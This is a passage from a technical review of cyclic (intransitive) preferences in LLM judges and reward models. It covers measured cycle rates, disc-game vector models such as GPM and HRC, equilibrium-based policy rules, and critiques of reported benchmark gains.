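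In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Jahan and colleagues tested three models on long answers. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV compared every pair among 80 responses. Most of the other judges in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, so newer models may have different rates.

| Study | Judge | Cyclic share | Share of what |
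|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Instructions, for a given set of three models |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Instructions, for a given set of three models |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models | 0.8–4.1% | Triples of summaries, judged for coherence |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% | Triples of answers |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | Triples of answers |
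| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15.3% | Triples of answers |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 0.8% | Triples among 80 responses |

These rates are not all comparable. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable when the response that appears in the first two comparisons wins both, because the third comparison then cannot complete a cycle. If they also left out every triple in which that response lost both, their rates would correspond to about 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 per cent of all triples.

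Cycles are more common when responses are close in quality. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the three models it compared performed similarly, and least often when one was clearly worse than the other two. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them about as often as coin flips would in every case, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to a bias towards answers in a particular position. Swapping the order of the two statements made JEV reverse its choice in 37 per cent of its least confident comparisons, but in none of its most confident ones.

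The average can be low even when a few prompts are badly inconsistent. Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle in between 33 and 67 per cent of documents, depending on the judge and the criterion. The worst case for coherence was a document with 17 cyclic triples out of 56, where the maximum possible is 20. They write that this uneven distribution is not random noise, but ruling out noise would require simulations from a fitted score, because cycles caused by noise would also be concentrated in documents whose summaries are nearly equal in quality.

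They also tested whether a judge's ranking of the eight summarisation systems comes closer to people's when it contradicts as few of the judge's preferences as possible. Compared with ranking by win rate, this method agreed with people on one more pair of systems for one judge, one fewer for another and the same number for two others.

JEV's 639 cyclic triangles imply only that the feedback arc set number is between 9 and 639, out of 3,160 pairs. Its preferences were less consistent in strength than in direction. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k by at least the larger of those two majorities. Every Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition. In JEV, i beat k in 98 per cent of such ordered triples, but by the required majority in only 80 per cent.

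Some studies report much higher figures because they use a different measure. Yu and colleagues' figure of 68 per cent for Qwen2.5-Max is the share of responses that belong to at least one cycle. If seven responses are perfectly ranked except that the last beats the first, this share is 100 per cent, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic and a reward can match all but one of the preferences. The measure also counts cycles made partly of ties, even though a reward can represent ties.

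Yu and colleagues then removed the inconsistent comparisons from the training data of a smaller judge. This cut the judge's score on their measure from 64 to 51 per cent, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports reductions of 11 to 37 percentage points in sets of five responses. Such figures depend on the size of the set, since deciding each comparison by a coin flip produces at least one cycle in 25 per cent of sets of three and 88 per cent of sets of five.

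Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise can explain the inconsistency. Seven open-weight models compared every pair of 50 items many times, in both orders and under four differently worded prompts. The items were jokes, Moral Machine pedestrians, American cities (by population) and radioactive isotopes (by half-life). For each model and task, the researchers fitted the probability of winning as an increasing function of the difference in Borda scores, simulated choices from that fit, and compared violations of strong stochastic transitivity in the simulated and actual choices. The test covers any model with a single score and independent noise, not only Bradley-Terry.

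Observed violations exceeded simulated ones in nearly all cases, even with the prompt and order held fixed. The average excess ranged from 0.02 to 9 percentage points. The simulation is only approximate when items' scores are widely spread, because Borda differences then no longer track score differences closely. This may especially affect easy factual comparisons.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several consistent orderings and switches between them from answer to answer. A mixture of orderings often predicted new choices better than a single one, but it cannot explain all the violations. For Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine task, the fitted mixture used only one ordering, yet the test still found more violations than one noisy ordering could produce. Violations also occurred without a conflict of values. When comparing city populations, which have a correct answer,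 DeepSeek-R1 14B violated strong stochastic transitivity in 42 per cent of cases and Gemma 4 31B in 12 per cent.

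## Models that can represent cycles

A model that gives each response a vector as well as a reward can represent some or all of the cyclic part of preferences that reward differences cannot. This can close the gaps between predicted and actual preference strengths and choices. Whether the trained policy also improves depends on how developers use the predictions to train it.

### How much each added plane removes

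Arrange the cyclic part as a matrix C, with c(i,j) in row i and column j. Since c(j,i) = −c(i,j), the matrix is skew-symmetric, and a standard theorem splits it into a sum of blocks of the form

τ × [p(i) q(j) − q(i) p(j)]

Each block has its own positive number τ and its own vectors p and q. The vectors from all the blocks have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The singular values of C, which measure its size in different directions, come in equal pairs (τ, τ), one pair per block.

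A block represents each response i as the point (√τ p(i), √τ q(i)) in a plane, at distance L(i) from the centre and angle θ(i). The block adds L(i) L(j) sin(θ(j) − θ(i)) to the log-odds of i over j. This raises the log-odds of i over responses less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and lowers them over responses less than half a turn clockwise. Responses spaced evenly around the centre form a cycle.

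The blocks are orthogonal, so their squares add up. Keeping the K blocks with the largest τ leaves

squared error over all pairs = τ(K+1)² + τ(K+2)² + ...

The squared error over all entries of the matrix, which contains each pair twice, is the sum of the remaining squared singular values. By the Eckart-Young theorem, no other choice of K blocks gives a smaller error.

Refitting the reward together with the blocks does not lower this limit either. Subtracting row and column averages from the matrix of errors removes all reward differences and never increases the squared error. This leaves C minus at most K blocks, so the same limit applies. The formula assumes that labellers compared every pair and all pairs have equal weight.

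The three-ranking example has one block, with τ = √3 log 2. A, B and C sit 120° apart, each about 0.89 from the centre. The log-odds of each preference around the cycle are the square of that distance times sin 120°, which equals log 2 and gives a preference probability of exactly 2/3. For n responses, (n − 1)/2 blocks, rounded down, always suffice, so one block is enough for any three responses.

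When a population is split equally among the ten rotations of one ranking, the model needs all four blocks to fit its preferences exactly. The ten items form 45 pairs, each with its own log-odds. A reward with K blocks has 45 − (9 − 2K)(8 − 2K)/2 free parameters, which reaches 45 only at K = 4.

| Blocks added to the reward | Free numbers | Squared cyclic part left | Root-mean-square error in log-odds |
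|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100% | 1.30 |
| 1 | 24 | 30% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 35 | 9% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 42 | 2% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 45 | 0% | 0 |

The number of cycles does not determine how many blocks a model needs. Two tournaments on seven responses arranged in a circle can each have 14 cyclic triangles and, when all majorities are the same size, equally large cyclic parts. If each response beats the next three, one block removes 91 per cent of the squared cyclic part. If each response beats those one, two and four places ahead, the three blocks are equal and one removes only a third. The difference grows with the number of responses, n. For the first kind of tournament, the first block's share tends to 8/π², or about 81 per cent. The second kind generalises to tournaments built from perfect squares, where each block removes 2/(n − 1) of the squared cyclic part, or about 2 per cent for 103 responses.

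Matching only the direction of each majority can take fewer blocks. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) studies this problem for games. With ten rotations, a single block gets the direction right for all 40 untied pairs. No single block can do this for the tournament with steps of one, two and four, because the three responses that each response beats form a cycle. In one plane, the responses that a given response beats lie within half a turn and are ranked by their angles, so they cannot form a cycle.

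### The general preference model

These planes come from research on games. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) studied agents that beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. They split any such game into ratings and a cyclic part, and called the game in a single plane the disc game. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes how a sum of disc games can represent any symmetric zero-sum game with finitely many options.

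Longer cycles don't always need more dimensions, because points spaced around one circle can form a cycle of any length. Balduzzi and colleagues state that longer cycles do need more, and this is true of their example, in which each agent beats the next and all other pairs tie.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Their general preference model (GPM) takes a prompt and one response and outputs a vector of 2K numbers, two for each of K planes. The predicted log-odds of one response over another are the sum of the disc-game scores across the planes. A Bradley-Terry reward is a special case with one plane, in which response i has the vector (r(i), 1).

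Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. They chose sets of three responses and switched criteria between pairs, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. GPM predicted all of the resulting preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50 and 63 per cent. No scalar reward can predict more than two thirds of the preferences in cycles of three. The experiment confirms that a trained network can represent cycles, but it is not evidence that people's preferences contain them, because Zhang and colleagues created the cycles by changing the criterion.

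### Combining a reward with vectors

Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model keeps an explicit reward and adds a GPM term:

log-odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + v(i)ᵀ W v(j)

Here v(i) is the vector of response i, scaled to length one, and W is a skew-symmetric matrix. The argument for the separate reward concerns a dominant response that beats every member of a cycle. GPM cannot represent this with one plane, because the responses that the dominant one beats would all have to lie in the same half-circle, where no cycle is possible. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) had already proved that a single disc game is either fully transitive or fully cyclic. With two planes, GPM can represent the cycle in one and the dominant response's advantage in the other.

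Huang and colleagues also claim that, for any fixed number of planes, there is a cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single response. Their proof repeats each member's coordinates in every plane and shows that no response can then beat them all. But longer vectors in a single plane produce the same scores and leave the other planes free, so the proof excludes a dominant response only for that one arrangement of the vectors.

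For some cycles, a model that must match the members' scores exactly cannot also represent a response that beats every member. Suppose the members' vectors span the whole space and each member's scores against the others add up to zero. Then the vectors add up to zero, so any new response's scores against the members also add up to zero, and it cannot beat them all. Adding a plane, which takes two more numbers per response, always removes this limit. Adding a separate reward also removes it and takes only one.

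One test used UltraFeedback data with a constructed cycle of three responses and a fourth response that beats all three. GPM with one plane failed to learn the cycle. HRC learned to identify the dominant response faster than GPM with two planes and reached higher final accuracy.

### Models that read both responses together

A full pairwise model takes the prompt and both responses as input together and predicts which response people prefer. It can represent any pattern of preferences, with no limit set by a number of planes. However, comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 runs of the model, while GPM and HRC need only 100 runs, followed by fast arithmetic on the vectors.

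Zhang and colleagues point out that a pairwise model's prediction also depends on which response comes first, and that shuffling the order in training does not fully remove this effect. Running the model in both orders and taking half the difference between the two log-odds makes the predictions consistent, but doubles the computation.

### Choosing a policy without a single score

A model that represents cycles does not provide a single score to maximise, so developers need another rule, such as the equilibrium of Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Some of these rules still discard the cyclic part of the preferences.

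Zhang and colleagues' training method, general preference optimisation, samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those with high average log-odds of being preferred over the sample. The cyclic part of these log-odds sums to zero for each response, so the average equals the least-squares reward for the sampled responses. Cycles can therefore affect training only by changing which responses the policy samples in later rounds.

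The average of the policies over many rounds provably approaches an equilibrium of a game scored in log-odds. NLHF uses win rates instead, and the two equilibria can differ. Suppose 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C and 90 per cent prefer C to A. The log-odds equilibrium outputs B about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the NLHF equilibrium. A beats the log-odds equilibrium in 51.9 per cent of comparisons. The two equilibria are the same when there is a Condorcet winner.

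Koriyama and Liang propose using the stationary distribution of a Markov chain as the policy. Let U(x,y) measure how strongly people prefer y to x. From the current response x, the chain moves to response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(U(x,y)). If U is a reward difference, x affects only the normalisation, so one step gives the usual RLHF policy.

Convergence is faster when a reward can nearly explain the preferences. Let m be the largest residual, minimized over all rewards. Each step multiplies the bound on the distance to the final distribution by the smaller of m and 1 − exp(−2m). In the three-ranking example with log-odds as U, that factor is log 2, or about 0.69. Koriyama and Liang also prove that when m is small, the first step approximately reproduces RLHF with average scores as the reward, and the second step adds most of the effect of the residuals. The same is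 true of a natural iteration for NLHF.

However, the chain's final distribution may not be an equilibrium. In the earlier example with an 80-10-10 reference model, the chain ends at about 74 per cent A, 9 per cent B and 17 per cent C. C still wins 61 per cent of comparisons against this distribution, compared with 62 per cent against the reference. Multiplying U by a larger constant would move the policy further from the reference.

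### The risk of fitting noise

Extra dimensions can also fit cycles that exist only in the labels. If people are evenly split on all three pairs of three responses and each pair gets one label, the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time. One block can fit that cycle and predict each choice with near certainty, although the population has no cycle. When each prompt has only one labelled pair, the model's predictions about cycles come from similar prompts or from its initial weights.

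### Do the reported gains come from cycles?

Both groups of researchers tested their models on RewardBench, which asks a model to identify the better of two responses. Huang and colleagues also used RewardBench 2, where the model usually picks the best of four, and they retrained all the models with the same settings. The table gives each method's highest average score among the vector sizes tested.

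| Test | Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
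| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The correct answers in these benchmarks contain no cycles, so a good enough scalar reward could get every question right. Cycles in the training data could still affect accuracy by distorting the fitted reward, but the scores do not show that they do.

Training settings probably explain much of GPM's largest gain over Bradley-Terry. With Gemma-2B and one plane, GPM led by 5.5 points in the original experiment and by 1.2 points in the rerun, mostly because the Bradley-Terry score rose by almost five points. The rerun gave every model the same temperature, a constant that divides the predicted log-odds during training. Zhang and colleagues list a temperature only for GPM.

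Having more free numbers per response cannot explain the original gain either. One version of GPM used a single plane, vectors of length one and no prompt-dependent scaling, so each response had only one free number, its angle, as it does in a scalar reward model. This version still scored 80.4, so the limited range of its scores may have mattered more than its ability to represent cycles.

HRC's leads of about one point are also hard to interpret. Removing one design feature at a time changed its RewardBench 2 average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, and the tables give only one score per configuration and don't report variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues emphasise the part of the benchmark whose questions have several valid answers, where HRC beat the best alternative by 0.98 points with either base model. All the scores on that part are multiples of 1/102, which suggests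 that it has 102 questions and that HRC led by one.

The vector term in HRC is not purely cyclic. Huang and colleagues report that the average vector in one trained model was about (0.13, −0.51), whereas their theory requires it to be zero. Write each vector as the average v̄ plus a remainder u(i). The vector term then equals

[u(i)ᵀ W v̄ − u(j)ᵀ W v̄] + u(i)ᵀ W u(j)

The part in brackets is a reward difference, so some of the vector term acts as a second scalar reward.

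Results from policy training raise similar doubts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-Turbo compared the policies' answers with its own. Zhang and colleagues' GPM-trained policies had higher win rates than the corresponding Bradley-Terry policies in all 12 comparisons, but they also wrote longer answers in each. After a correction for length, their win rates were lower in 10 of the 12.

Huang and colleagues also varied the weight of the vector term. Their preferred schedule gives it zero weight in the first round and doubles the weight of the reward. After that round, the length-corrected win rate was higher than with the full model, at 40.3 against 39.7 per cent with one preference model and 39.8 against 38.6 per cent with another. After three rounds, the win rate was 41.9 per cent with the preferred schedule, 40.6 per cent with constant weights and 38.7 per cent with a schedule that emphasised the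 vector term early. First-round results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, were mixed. Doubling the reward's weight also strengthens each update, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of cycles, but they give little reason to think the vector term caused the gains.

A more direct test would use prompts with enough human labels to estimate cycle sums. If the vector model does better because it can represent cycles, its advantage should be concentrated in triangles where people's cycle sums are far from zero, and its predicted cycle sums should match those of people whose labels were not used in training. Researchers could also train both kinds of model on labels simulated from a Bradley-Terry reward. Any advantage the vector model still had on those labels would have to come from capacity or training settings.

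Another control is to centre the vectors for each prompt, move the reward differences they contain into the reward, and delete the rest. If accuracy stays the same, the model was not using cycles. The one-eighth law also limits the possible benefit in advance. The cyclic part estimated from the Chatbot Arena votes is small, so a vector model would have very little to gain on that data.
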